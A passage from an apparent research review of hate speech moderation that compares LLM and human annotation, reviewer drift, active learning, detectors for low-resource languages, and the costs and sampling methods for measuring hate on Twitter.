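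It is hard to know whether a reviewer's judgment about hate speech was correct, because somebody else has to check it, and that person may also be tired or have a different opinion. The system also gets this feedback only for posts it passes to reviewers, so if it stops consulting a reviewer, it cannot detect when that reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use the accuracy records to monitor workers, and that giving the detector more cases reduces human oversight when the detector is the one making mistakes.

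### Has the detector changed, or the reviewer?

DriftGuard treats the labels as correct and looks for changes in the posts and the detector. Mou and colleagues assume that the posts and their correct labels follow a stable pattern, and look for changes in the reviewer. On a real platform, the posts, the detector and the reviewers can all change at once. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 of every 100 flagged posts in January but only 70 in June. The detector may have become less precise, or the reviewers may have become desensitised, as the Swiss students did.

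*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to tell these apart when the reviewer is an LLM. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed "anchor set". If the LLM later scores those posts differently, the LLM itself has changed. The same check could work for human reviewers if the anchor posts were mixed in with ordinary ones and the reviewers did not remember them. Tseng and colleagues recommend similar hidden "gold" tasks, but advise managers to replace them regularly. A project that wanted to measure change over the years would have to keep some of them.

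Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses an LLM for most of the labelling behind its estimates of how much content breaks its rules, but still relies on people to check the LLM's work. According to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026), replacing human labels with the LLM's cut costs by a factor of more than 30 and made labelling ten times faster. The company retests the LLM on a fixed set to detect technical faults and on newly labelled sets to detect changes in content. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), people also check a random sample of each day's items. Because the sample is random, it can reveal violations that the LLM missed.

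The labels in an anchor set can also go out of date. If "our guests" has become a sneer, a reviewer who now labels an old post containing it as hateful may be misreading the post or applying a rule that changed after the post was first labeled. Someone with authority over the rules has to decide whether the old label still stands before anyone counts the new one as a mistake.

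## German TikTok comments: human labels against language model labels

Pinterest uses LLM labels to measure how much content breaks its rules. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tested whether such labels can also replace human labels in training a detector. They trained the same classifiers on German TikTok comments labelled by crowd workers and by two LLMs, and the classifiers trained on the most LLM labels usually did best. This result is the most direct challenge to the case for continued human annotation. But people still wrote the rules and labelled the test set, and the researchers did not test the classifiers on later comments.

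### From 277,902 comments to seven training conditions

The researchers collected comments from the official TikTok accounts of six German political parties, covering January 2024 to September 2025. After they removed duplicates, comments without real text and comments in languages other than German, 277,902 remained. They wanted to detect hostility towards immigrants, so they had Llama 3.3, an open LLM, pick out the comments that discussed immigration. It kept 25,974.

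To check this filter, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a sample of 500 discarded comments, and it found no reference to immigration in any of them. With a sample of this size, up to about 0.6% of the discarded comments, or some 1,500, could still refer to immigration. GPT-5.2 may also miss the same coded insults as Llama, and the researchers acknowledge that a human check would be stronger.

Six crowd workers from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, then labelled 5,000 of the remaining comments. For 1,200 of these, three or six workers labelled each comment and the majority decided the answer. These formed the gold set. The other 3,800 had one label each and served as training data. The seven training conditions were:

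- 3,800 comments labelled by people
- the same 3,800 labelled by an LLM
- 24,774 comments labelled by an LLM
- up to 530 comments chosen at random and labelled by people
- up to 530 chosen at random and labelled by an LLM
- up to 530 chosen by active learning and labelled by people
- up to 530 chosen by active learning and labelled by an LLM

The researchers ran each LLM condition with GPT-5.2 and with Qwen3.5, an open model. In each condition, they trained four encoders (small language models that developers fine-tune as classifiers) ten times, with a different random seed each time.

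### Two questions instead of one

In a first pilot, ten crowd workers answered a single question, whether a comment was anti-immigrant. Their agreement was very low (kappa of 0.175), apparently because they disagreed about what counted as criticising immigration policy and what counted as attacking immigrants.

The researchers therefore split the decision into two questions. The first was whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy. The second was whether it portrayed immigrants negatively, for instance by stereotyping them or blaming them for economic problems. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. For example, one commenter wrote that he had lived in Germany as a foreigner for 50 years and had never been unemployed. All six workers answered yes to the first question and no to the second.

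With two questions, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.49 in a second pilot and 0.43 in the main round. The two questions may not fully explain the improvement, because the workers were also different and the researchers had dropped two of the eight they recruited, one of them for rarely agreeing with the others.

GPT-5.2 also did better with two questions, matching the gold set on 84.4% of comments, compared with 77.3% with one. Some of the improvement may have come from a better definition of hostility. The one-question prompt counted opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant, while the second of the two questions was about how the comment portrayed immigrants.

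### More labels, better classifiers

The table gives macro-F1 on the test set for each encoder, and in the last column the average F1 for hostile comments alone.

| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | XLM-R | Average | Hostile only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.59 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.739 | 0.61 |
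| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 0.62 |
| 3,800 from Qwen3.5 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 | 0.710 | 0.59 |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.61 |

With equal numbers of labels, GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as the crowd workers', except that ModernGBERT did better with GPT-5.2's. With 24,774 labels, GPT-5.2 was ahead by 2.4 to 4.5 points on three encoders and behind by 2.2 points on german-bert.

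A single failed training run could explain the exception. A classifier that labels every comment harmless would score about 0.44 on this test. If one of the ten german-bert runs did this, the other nine averaged about 0.75, slightly better than with human labels. Such a failure would also explain why scores in this condition varied about three times as much as in the matching Qwen3.5 condition.

The ModernGBERT classifier trained on human labels caught about 67% of hostile comments, and half of its flags were correct. The one trained on 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels caught about 75%, and 57% of its flags were correct. These figures are estimates from the published F1 scores and error ratios. Neither classifier is accurate enough to remove comments without review.

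The paper is inconsistent about Qwen3.5. According to the abstract, both LLMs outperformed human supervision, but according to the introduction, Qwen3.5 only matched it. The table supports the introduction. Even with 24,774 labels, Qwen3.5 was ahead on two encoders and behind on two, with an average lead of less than half a point. It had a small advantage on hostile comments alone. With 3,800 labels, it was behind on all four encoders.

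The abstract also attributes the LLMs' success to the two-question format. This is true for 3,800 labels, where GPT-5.2's one-question labels did worse than human labels on every encoder. But with 24,774 one-question labels, the average was 0.745, compared with 0.732 for human labels. The larger number of labels made up for most of the prompt's weakness.

The largest gain therefore came with both a different source of labels and 6.5 times as many of them. More human labels would probably also have improved the classifier somewhat, but nobody trained one on 24,774 of them. The test favoured the human labels in one respect, because the same six workers labelled both the training comments and the gold set, but GPT-5.2's labels still did at least as well.

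*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes a study of media bias with a similar result. Three or more LLMs voted on 48,330 labels, and classifiers trained only on these labels performed close to or better than those trained on expert labels. They also outperformed the LLMs that supplied the labels.

### What the labels cost

Human labels for 5,000 comments cost $416, while GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28. Qwen3.5 would have cost about $73 on rented processors. Hakimi and colleagues put the cost of the 3,800 human labels used for training at $316 and conclude that the LLM did better at roughly a tenth of the cost.

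This calculation overstates the cost of human training labels. It spreads the $416 evenly over the 5,000 comments, but the workers made 4,350 judgements for the gold set and 3,800 for training. Splitting the main round's pay by number of judgements instead gives a cost of about $165 for the training labels and about $250 for the gold set. On that basis, GPT-5.2 cost about a sixth as much as the human training labels.

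A project that does without human training labels still needs the gold set, so its labelling bill would fall by a third, from $416 to about $280. The saving grows with the amount of training data. At the same rate per judgement, 24,774 human labels would have cost about $1,070. These figures exclude the time researchers spent on guidelines, which both people and LLMs needed, and the strain on people who read abuse for a living, which is a separate argument for using LLMs.

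### Does it matter which comments people label?

In the active learning conditions, the classifier started with 30 labelled comments and chose 50 more in each of ten rounds. The researchers tried four ways of choosing, and the best was to pick the comments the classifier was least certain about. The table compares this method with random choice after the last round, using macro-F1 averaged over the four encoders.

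| Labels from | Random choice | Least certain comments |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.691 | 0.707 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.704 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.668 | 0.673 |

Hakimi and colleagues conclude that no method reliably beat random sampling. With human labels, choosing uncertain comments did beat it on all four encoders, but by only 1.6 points on average. Adding another 3,270 randomly chosen human labels raised scores by about four points.

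The Llama filter had already raised the share of hostile comments, which is much of what active learning usually does. Of the 5,000 comments people labelled, 23% were hostile. In the full set of 277,902, only about 2% were hostile according to GPT-5.2's labels, so a random sample of 530 would have contained about 11 hostile comments. Active learning is more useful when hostile comments are that rare.

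Comments that a classifier is uncertain about also tend to be the ones people dispute. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticises the usual assumption that each item has one true label, and recommends that a system choose which person or LLM to ask as well as which items to label. In the TikTok study, each training comment went to one worker, and in the main round the strictest worker labelled 37% of comments hostile and the most lenient 16%. What the classifier learned from a disputed comment therefore depended partly on which worker labelled it.

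*Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) replaced the human annotators in the active learning loop with a group of small LLMs and reports performance comparable to human annotation. But when a label costs a tenth of a cent, a project can afford to label every comment, so it has little reason to choose carefully which ones to label.

### Hostility to immigrants, or criticism of policy?

On the same 5,000 comments, the crowd labelled 22.8% hostile, GPT-5.2 28.1% and Qwen3.5 37.3%. GPT-5.2's rate on the filtered comments, 21.8%, is not comparable with the 21.7% in the gold set, though Hakimi and colleagues point out that the two are close. The researchers deliberately included extra comments that looked hostile in the sample for people to label.

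The differences were concentrated in certain topics. The table shows the share of comments each source labelled hostile.

| Topic | Comments | Crowd | GPT-5.2, one question | GPT-5.2, two questions | Qwen3.5, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and economic competition | 293 | 33% | 62% | 34% | 49% |
| Angela Merkel, her party and 2015 | 218 | 18% | 44% | 39% | 43% |
| Hostility to individuals | 213 | 13% | 35% | 16% | 40% |
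| Border control | 51 | 33% | 78% | 82% | 88% |
| Islam | 38 | 66% | 87% | 63% | 92% |

When asked a single question, GPT-5.2 tended to flag any negative comment that mentioned immigration. Asking two questions mostly fixed this for comments about welfare, but not for comments about Merkel, who was chancellor when large numbers of refugees arrived in 2015. Similar overall rates can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 and the crowd labelled nearly the same share of comments about Islam hostile, but they agreed on only half of the individual comments.

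Every version of both LLMs flagged far more comments about border control than the crowd workers did. Hakimi and colleagues interpret this as a failure to distinguish comments about policy from comments about people. However, their guidelines list demands for stricter borders as a way of portraying immigrants negatively, so the LLMs may have followed the written rule more literally than the workers did. If so, the solution is to clarify the rule rather than improve the labels.

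The classifiers learned these patterns from the labels, although border control was too small a topic to affect the overall scores. Classifiers trained on language model labels also made a larger share of their errors with high confidence. Depending on the encoder, 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 0.90 when the classifiers were trained on human labels, compared with 11% to 30% for the large GPT-5.2 training set and 21% to 39% for Qwen3.5. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to reviewers would therefore show them a smaller share of the errors from classifiers trained on language model labels. The higher confidence may be partly due to the larger amount of training data.

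### One expert, six crowd workers and no later comments

To check the gold set, a domain expert labelled 120 of its comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of them (a kappa of 0.73). Agreement was 96.3% where the workers had been unanimous and 71.8% where they had split. The expert agreed with Qwen3.5 on 75.8% of the comments, and in 26 of the 29 disagreements Qwen3.5 labelled the comment hostile and the expert did not. The researchers report no such comparison for GPT-5.2.

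This is good evidence that the majority labels are reasonable, at least where the workers agreed. It is weaker evidence for the training labels, each of which came from a single worker. The pay for the main round allowed about ten seconds per comment. Two workers also agreed with each other much less on average (a kappa of 0.47) than the expert agreed with the majority.

The study shows that GPT-5.2 can match quick labels from individual crowd workers, but it did not test labels from context experts. Although all six workers lived in Germany and presumably knew its politics, the researchers did not recruit them for their experience of immigration or ask about their political views. Context experts might have labelled the comments differently, as the Chicago residents did, and nobody has checked whether an LLM would match them.

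The test was not chronological either, because the gold set came from the same 21 months as the training comments. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that performance on later material may differ. They could have trained on comments from 2024 and tested on those from 2025, once with human labels and once with LLM labels, to see whether performance declines faster with one kind of label.

Their own conclusion is that people remain essential as evaluators, while LLMs can supply most training labels. For a detector in use, evaluation is itself continuing work, because a gold set goes out of date. It also has to be fairly large. The test set contained about 221 hostile comments, which is enough to measure recall to within about six percentage points either way. Without the topic filter, finding that many would have meant reading about 11,000 comments. (*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate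 Speech Moderation* tested a similar LLM, GPT-5.1, on representative tweets.)

### A few hundred human labels on top

Hakimi and colleagues never combined human and language model labels for training. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) combined them in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, while moving a classifier between three English datasets whose makers had collected and defined hate speech differently. This is domain shift, though not the kind that happens over time. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random hateful post higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

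| Human labels from the new dataset | Human labels only | Llama 3 labels plus human labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.672 | 0.861 |
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 |

These figures are for randomly chosen posts. Labels from Llama 3, a small LLM from 2024, helped more than the first 1,000 human labels, but by 2,000 the human labels alone had almost caught up. The best combination needed 200 to 800 human labels, depending on the datasets, to beat every method that used no human labels. As in the German study, how the posts were chosen made little difference overall.

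The human labels helped partly by correcting the LLM. On one dataset, 35% of Llama 3's confident labels were wrong, and 99% of those errors were harmless posts it had labeled hateful. A better LLM would leave fewer mistakes to correct. The benefit was not universal. On the official test set for one of the datasets, the combination Shubeli and colleagues tried scored at most 0.683 even with 2,000 human labels, while Llama 3 alone scored 0.763.

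### Languages and dialects with fewer resources

German is well represented in the text LLMs learn from. There is less evidence for many other languages, and *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) criticises earlier studies for covering a single language without a rigorous comparison with models trained on human labels.

In the best recent test, *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect label them for sexism. In a pilot, they had required only that annotators live in the dialect's country. Some of those annotators labelled very differently from the rest, so the researchers then also required annotators to be citizens born there.

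Given the annotators' definition and a few examples, GPT-5.6 Terra scored a macro-F1 of 0.799 across the three dialects. AraBERT, an Arabic encoder trained on thousands of the human labels, scored 0.771. GPT-5.6 Terra's advantage was clear for Moroccan and almost absent for Egyptian. Four LLMs built specifically for Arabic did worse than the trained encoders.

The encoders and GPT-5.6 Terra had similar scores but made opposite errors. The encoders missed 12% to 26% of the comments that all three annotators considered sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra missed only 3% to 11%, but 71% to 86% of its errors were false alarms. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 false alarms that the encoders had avoided. Of these, 35 were religious or modesty advice, such as a comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation, and another 22 were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law.

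For 23 of the 35 pieces of religious advice, all three annotators had said the comment was not sexist. Local judgement seems to add something here that a strong LLM lacks. But each panel had two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31, and other women in the same countries might agree with the LLM's labels.

Older models, all from early 2025 or before, did much worse in Bangla. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) had 17 LLMs label comments while playing annotators with different identities. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its label for 31% of comments depending on whether it was told that it was a journalist or that it was not. The researchers judged none of the models "human-like", but their standard included a kappa of at least 0.85 with the human labels, far above the agreement between the German crowd workers. The models also had to choose between six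 overlapping labels.

The evidence from Africa is also dated. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) reports an average F1 of 64.5 to 68.9 for encoders trained on human labels in 15 languages, against 24.3 for Gemma 1.1, a small LLM that received only instructions. But human labels can be shared between languages. In *AfriHate* (2025), training one model on all the languages together raised F1 by 10.8 points for Zulu, which had few hateful examples.

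*LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a moderation system for Singapore, used people to choose the LLMs that would label its training data. Six people and six LLMs labelled the same examples, and the three LLMs that best matched the people then labelled the whole training set. The resulting detector, which covers more than hate speech, had an F1 of 88 for the local variety of English but only 67 for Tamil.

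Human labels are not a neutral standard for dialects either. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators called fewer tweets offensive when researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. The same information may not help an LLM. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that explicitly describing someone as a dialect speaker made LLMs more biased than showing the models text in the dialect, though its tasks did not involve labelling hate speech.

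*Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) uses LLMs to simulate the context expert. It cites the Chicago study as a reason to consult people with inside knowledge, but its "community agents" are LLMs supplied with Wikipedia articles about the targeted group. A moderator LLM consults an agent when it is unsure. The system caught 75% of hateful texts on average, while ordinary prompts to the same model caught 42% to 59%.

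Wikipedia can explain a reference to racial segregation, but it is less likely to cover an insult that appeared last month. Crowd workers also supplied the correct answers in this test, so its results cannot show whether the agents judge texts as members of the six groups would. The researchers could find out by asking people from those groups to label the same 600 texts.

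## One day of Twitter: what human review could catch and what it would cost

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on posts that researchers had chosen because they were likely to be hateful. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a 2026 study led by Manuel Tonneau of the University of Oxford, drew its samples from all tweets posted on 21 September 2022. Hate was so rare that no detector could reliably pick it out, but detectors could sort tweets so that people found it much faster. The researchers conclude that a platform could afford enough reviewers to prevent most exposure to hate, assuming the reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see.

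### 706 hateful tweets in 240,000

The researchers started with 375 million tweets and retweets that another team had collected about ten minutes after posting. They left out the retweets and drew 30,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. For each language and country they drew another 15,000 tweets, giving those with more early engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes) a higher chance of selection. The samples totaled 540,000 tweets. The random samples represent what people posted, and the weighted ones represent what other users reacted to.

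Three native or near-native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's rules at the time. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.50. They discussed tweets without a majority label, and the lead researcher checked every tweet that any of them had labelled hateful.

Across the eight languages, 706 of the 240,000 random tweets were hateful, or 0.29%. The rate ranged from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. The researchers estimate that people posted about 225,000 hateful tweets in these languages that day, 11,000 of them violent. Someone who read 200 tweets a day in the order they appeared would see a hateful one about every two days.

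The rate of hate speech depends on the definition. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled 240,000 tweets from the same day using a definition that also covered hatred of political groups, and found an average prevalence of 0.7%. The German rate was 1.0%, four times the later study's 0.25%. About two-thirds of the German hate in *HATEDAY* was political.

### Four out of five stayed online

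About 80% of the hateful tweets were still available five months after they were posted. Of the 20.4% that were gone, less than half (8.6% of all hateful tweets) had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account. The rest had been deleted individually, and the data does not show whether Twitter or the author deleted them. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of users who posted a hateful tweet in the sample and 8.2% of users who did not.

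After adjusting for language and a few features of each tweet, the researchers found that hateful tweets were 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than others (95% confidence interval −0.4 to +5.6). In a similar comparison with neutral tweets, scams were 29 points more likely to disappear and adult content 17 points. Twitter could evidently remove some kinds of content far more often than hate. Of these last two results, only the one for scams also held in the four-country sample.

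The evidence on severity is weaker. Twelve of the 60 violent tweets (20%) had disappeared, almost the same share as for other hateful tweets. With so few violent tweets, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more. Hateful tweets with more early engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear, but this pattern was statistically significant only in the language sample. The researchers therefore report that they detected no priorities, which does not prove that Twitter had none.

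Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, so the five months cover two managements. The researchers attribute the low removal rate mainly to the earlier one, which had about a month to act. They could not see anything Twitter removed in the first ten minutes. To look for signs of instant blocking, they searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases such as "death to jews" and found 90 matches, of which only five were violent hate. Twitter therefore did not block every such tweet at once, and even an extreme phrase is a poor test of whether a tweet is hateful.

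### Poor judges, useful sorters

The researchers tested Google's Perspective, GPT-5.1 and widely used open detectors. Perspective's "identity attack" score ranked tweets better than any open detector in all eight languages, but no threshold gave it both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1, which answered only "hate" or "not hate", had high recall but very low precision.

Much of the problem is that hateful tweets are so rare. At this prevalence, if a detector caught 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, only 5% of the tweets it flagged would be hateful. To raise that share to 50% while still catching 90% of hateful tweets, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 380 of the others.

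Insults and swearing that do not target a protected group are far more common than hate and use many of the same words. They made up 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of scores. Other false alarms quoted hate speech or depended on context that the detector lacked.

In the earlier study, Tonneau and colleagues compared the same detectors on three kinds of test using average precision, which is 100% if every hateful post ranks above every harmless one. The detectors averaged 87% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9% on the random tweets. Part of this gap comes from differences in how common hateful posts are in each test, because even a random ranking scores about as high as their share of the posts.

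GPT-5.1's result may understate what an LLM can do. Under its prompt, "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group counted as hate, while the annotators looked for direct attacks or the promotion of violence, so some of its false alarms may reflect this difference in definition. The researchers also did not ask it for a score for ranking tweets, and newer LLMs may do better.

A detector can be useful without being right about every tweet if people review the highest-scoring tweets first, which is called triage. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Out of a million tweets, reviewers would read 32,000 and find about 1,450 of the 2,900 hateful ones, or one in every 22 they read. If they read tweets at random, they would find one in 345. If the detector's output were acted on without review, it would be wrong about 95% of the time on these 32,000 tweets, but when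 a person makes the decision, most of those mistakes only take up reviewers' time.

### Finding more hate gets harder

The remaining 1,450 hateful tweets are scattered among 968,000 others, or about one in 670. To catch a larger share of hate, people have to read more harmless posts for each hateful one they find. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) call this the cost-recall trade-off in *NAIJAHATE*.

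| Tweets tested | Share reviewed | Share of hateful tweets found |
|---|---|---|
| Eight languages, 2026 study | 3.2% | about 50% |
| Most samples in *HATEDAY* | 1% | 20% to 40% |
| Most samples in *HATEDAY* | 10% | 70% to 90% |
| Nigeria, *NAIJAHATE* | 1% | 60% |
| Nigeria, *NAIJAHATE* | 10% | 76% |

Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023. A dozen people reading about 800 tweets each could review 1% of them, or 9,200. At the measured prevalence of 0.16%, about 1,470 of the day's tweets would be hateful, and the reviewers would find about 880 (60%) of those. Reviewing the next 9% would mean reading another 82,800 tweets to find about 240 more hateful ones, or one in 350. These figures are approximate because the random test sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, which gives the 60% a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

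The Nigerian result at 1% is better than most of the earlier eight-language study's results, probably because the detector had learned from local examples. Four annotators, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, labelled about 4,000 training tweets. The best detectors trained on these tweets had an average precision of 34% on random tweets, compared with 4% for Perspective and 3% for GPT-3.5. A detector trained on American posts gave high hate scores to a Hausa greeting because one word is spelled like an antisemitic slur in English.

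The labels seem to have mattered more than exposure to Nigerian language. A model pretrained on 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets did no better than one pretrained on general English tweets when both were then trained on the same labels. Detectors trained on two narrower Nigerian datasets scored only 2% and 3%, so the labels also had to cover many kinds of hate. This is strong evidence for labelling local posts, but, as in the AI4Dignity project, no outsiders labelled the same tweets for comparison.

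The study also shows the danger of collecting posts by keyword, as the Myanmar team did. The researchers first searched for training examples using a list of 134 words for hate or for groups that it often targets. About 46 of the 49 hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of these words. Active learning found more varied examples and produced better detectors, although it had made little difference in the German TikTok study.

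In *HATEDAY*, detectors did better in languages and countries where academic datasets covered the same targets as real hate (a correlation of 0.76). The number of labelled posts made no significant difference. This would suggest choosing examples more carefully instead of labelling more, but there were only 12 data points. Perspective was the best detector in ten of them, and its training data is not public, so it is unclear why the contents of academic datasets should have affected it.

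### The price of preventing 80%

To estimate how many reviewers Twitter would need, the 2026 study simulated triage in each language:

1. Perspective gives every tweet a score for hatefulness.
2. The system multiplies the score by log(1 + early engagement), so that popular tweets move up the list.
3. Reviewers start at the top. Each reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three people read each tweet, so each reviewer adds about 267 tweets a day to the total.
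4. If a hateful tweet is among those reviewed, its engagement counts as prevented.

Because of the second step, a tweet with a hatefulness score of 0.3 and 50 interactions gets about 1.2 points, while one with a score of 0.9 and no interactions gets 0. Two-thirds of hateful tweets had no engagement in the first ten minutes, so reviewers would see them last.

Twitter reported its moderator numbers by language in 2023, and the researchers assumed that 31% of these moderators dealt with hate speech. With that many reviewers, human review would prevent an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate across the six languages with figures. The reduction would be meaningful in English, French and German but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Twitter had cut staff since September 2022, when the tweets were posted, so these estimates may be too low for that time.

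The next table gives the annual cost of reaching 80%. Percentages are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Goal | English | German | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement, three reviewers per tweet | 1.3% | $20.7 million | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement, one reviewer per tweet | 0.4% | $6.9 million | 2.6% |
| Find 80% of hateful tweets, three reviewers per tweet | 8.2% | $13.6 million | 16.6% |

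For English, 1.3% of revenue is about $66 million, enough for some 1,130 full-time positions. Covering all eight languages would require 21,665 positions and about $400 million. Arabic and Turkish account for much of the total because detectors rank hate speech poorly in those languages. Perspective does not officially support Turkish, but it did better on Turkish than the one open detector the researchers tested.

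The researchers call these costs feasible because they are below the maximum fines. The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover, and Germany's law at the time allowed up to €50 million. The cost for all eight languages exceeds the 6% maximum under the EU's Digital Services Act, but that law does not cover most of the tweets involved. A company will also consider how likely a fine is and how large it would be. The EU's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaking transparency rules, not for leaving hate online. Platforms have also been cutting moderation costs, and Meta has moved to replace human reviewers with AI.

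### What the simulation assumes

The most important assumption is that reviewers correctly identify all the hate they see, which the study's own annotators did not do. In a check of 423 tweets with a final label of "hateful", all three annotators had chosen that label for only 103, and only one had chosen it for 169 (40%). Discussion or the lead researcher's check must have settled the labels of those 169 tweets. Three similar reviewers deciding by majority vote would have missed them. If popular tweets are equally hard to judge, a system designed to prevent 80% of engagement would prevent only about 48%.

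The simulation also does not count harmless tweets that reviewers would remove by mistake. In the example of a million tweets, 30,550 of the 32,000 that people review are not hateful. If reviewers misjudged just 2% of these, they would remove about 610 legitimate tweets while looking for 1,450 hateful ones. They would have 36 seconds for each decision, eight hours a day. The simulation does not account for reviewers getting tired or growing used to insults.

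Engagement is a rough substitute for exposure, because people see many tweets without reacting to them. The simulation also uses the same ten minutes of engagement to rank tweets and to measure success. Real reviewers cannot prevent reactions that have already happened and would need to predict which tweets will spread later. The top 1% of the 706 hateful tweets, or about seven tweets, received roughly half of the engagement with them, so a few popular tweets can change the result a great deal. This may be why, compared with finding 80% of hateful tweets, preventing 80% of engagement costs more in German but far less in English.

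The estimate assumes wages of $20 an hour for English, adjusted for local prices in other languages, down to $4.53 for Arabic. It leaves out managers, training, offices and software, so the true cost would be higher. But platforms often use one reviewer per tweet instead of three, which would cut the cost by two-thirds but remove a check on mistakes. Platforms also have information that the researchers lacked, such as user reports and an account's history, which could improve the ranking.

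The study attributes persistent hate to how platforms spend their money, "not technical limits". Its results show that Twitter could have found much more hate with more reviewers, but not that it could have prevented 80% of exposure at these prices, because nobody tested how accurately reviewers would do the work.

### How many posts a performance review needs

Like the Swiss project's checks of flagged comments, triage can show a system's precision but not its recall. Suppose a platform believes its system catches 80% of hateful posts and wants to check this to within 5 points either way, with 95% confidence. The number of hateful posts it needs is:

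n = 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 246

At a prevalence of 0.29%, people would have to label about 85,000 random posts to find 246 hateful ones. With three reviewers per post, and the simulation's reading speed and wage for English, this would take 2,550 hours and cost about $51,000 for one language. A large company could easily pay this several times a year, but a small civil society group could not. Even the 2026 study, the largest manual labelling effort in hate speech research, found too few hateful tweets for this level of precision in any single language. The random English sample had 58, so it could measure a recall of 80% only to within about ten points.

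Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose a way to reduce the number. The Act, an EU law, requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation but does not define the term. Wei and colleagues argue that the term should mean precision and recall, because a ten-keyword filter was almost 95% accurate on a set of news comments but caught only a third of the toxic ones.

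Their method is stratified sampling, in which a detector divides posts into bands by score and people label a random sample from each band. They label a larger share of the bands where hate is more common, then weight the results to correct for this. With the million tweets from the earlier example, it could work like this:

| Band | Tweets | Share labelled | Labels | Hateful tweets found | Weight | Estimated total |
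|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3.2% of scores | 32,000 | 1 in 10 | 3,200 | 145 | 10 | 1,450 |
| All others | 968,000 | 1 in 50 | 19,360 | 29 | 50 | 1,450 |

Each hateful tweet in the top band counts as ten, and each one in the lower band counts as 50. The weighted counts add up to the correct total of 2,900 hateful tweets. Without these weights, the estimated share of hateful tweets would be 0.77% instead of 0.29%. This estimate takes 22,560 labels, while a simple random sample would need about 33,500 for the same precision.

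Using more bands can further reduce the number of labels needed. In a simulation on news comments, Wei and colleagues needed up to half as many labels as with random sampling. Toxic comments were much more common there than hate was on Twitter, so the reduction may not apply to Twitter. Even if it did, the recall check above would still need more than 42,000 labels. A poor detector makes the method less efficient but does not bias the result, because people label a sample from every band.

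Pinterest uses a version of this method. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes how the company gives items without a risk score a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content can still be selected. It also describes the risk of favouring high scores too strongly. People would then label very few low-scoring posts, and each violation among them would count so heavily that one more or one fewer could change the estimate substantially.

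An LLM could supply the labels for a fraction of the cost, as the German TikTok study showed, but even small error rates matter because hate is rare. If an LLM wrongly labelled 1% of harmless tweets as hateful, a random sample would contain more than three of these errors for every hateful tweet. People could correct the estimate by checking a sample of the LLM's labels, including some for tweets it labelled harmless.

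### The closure of Perspective

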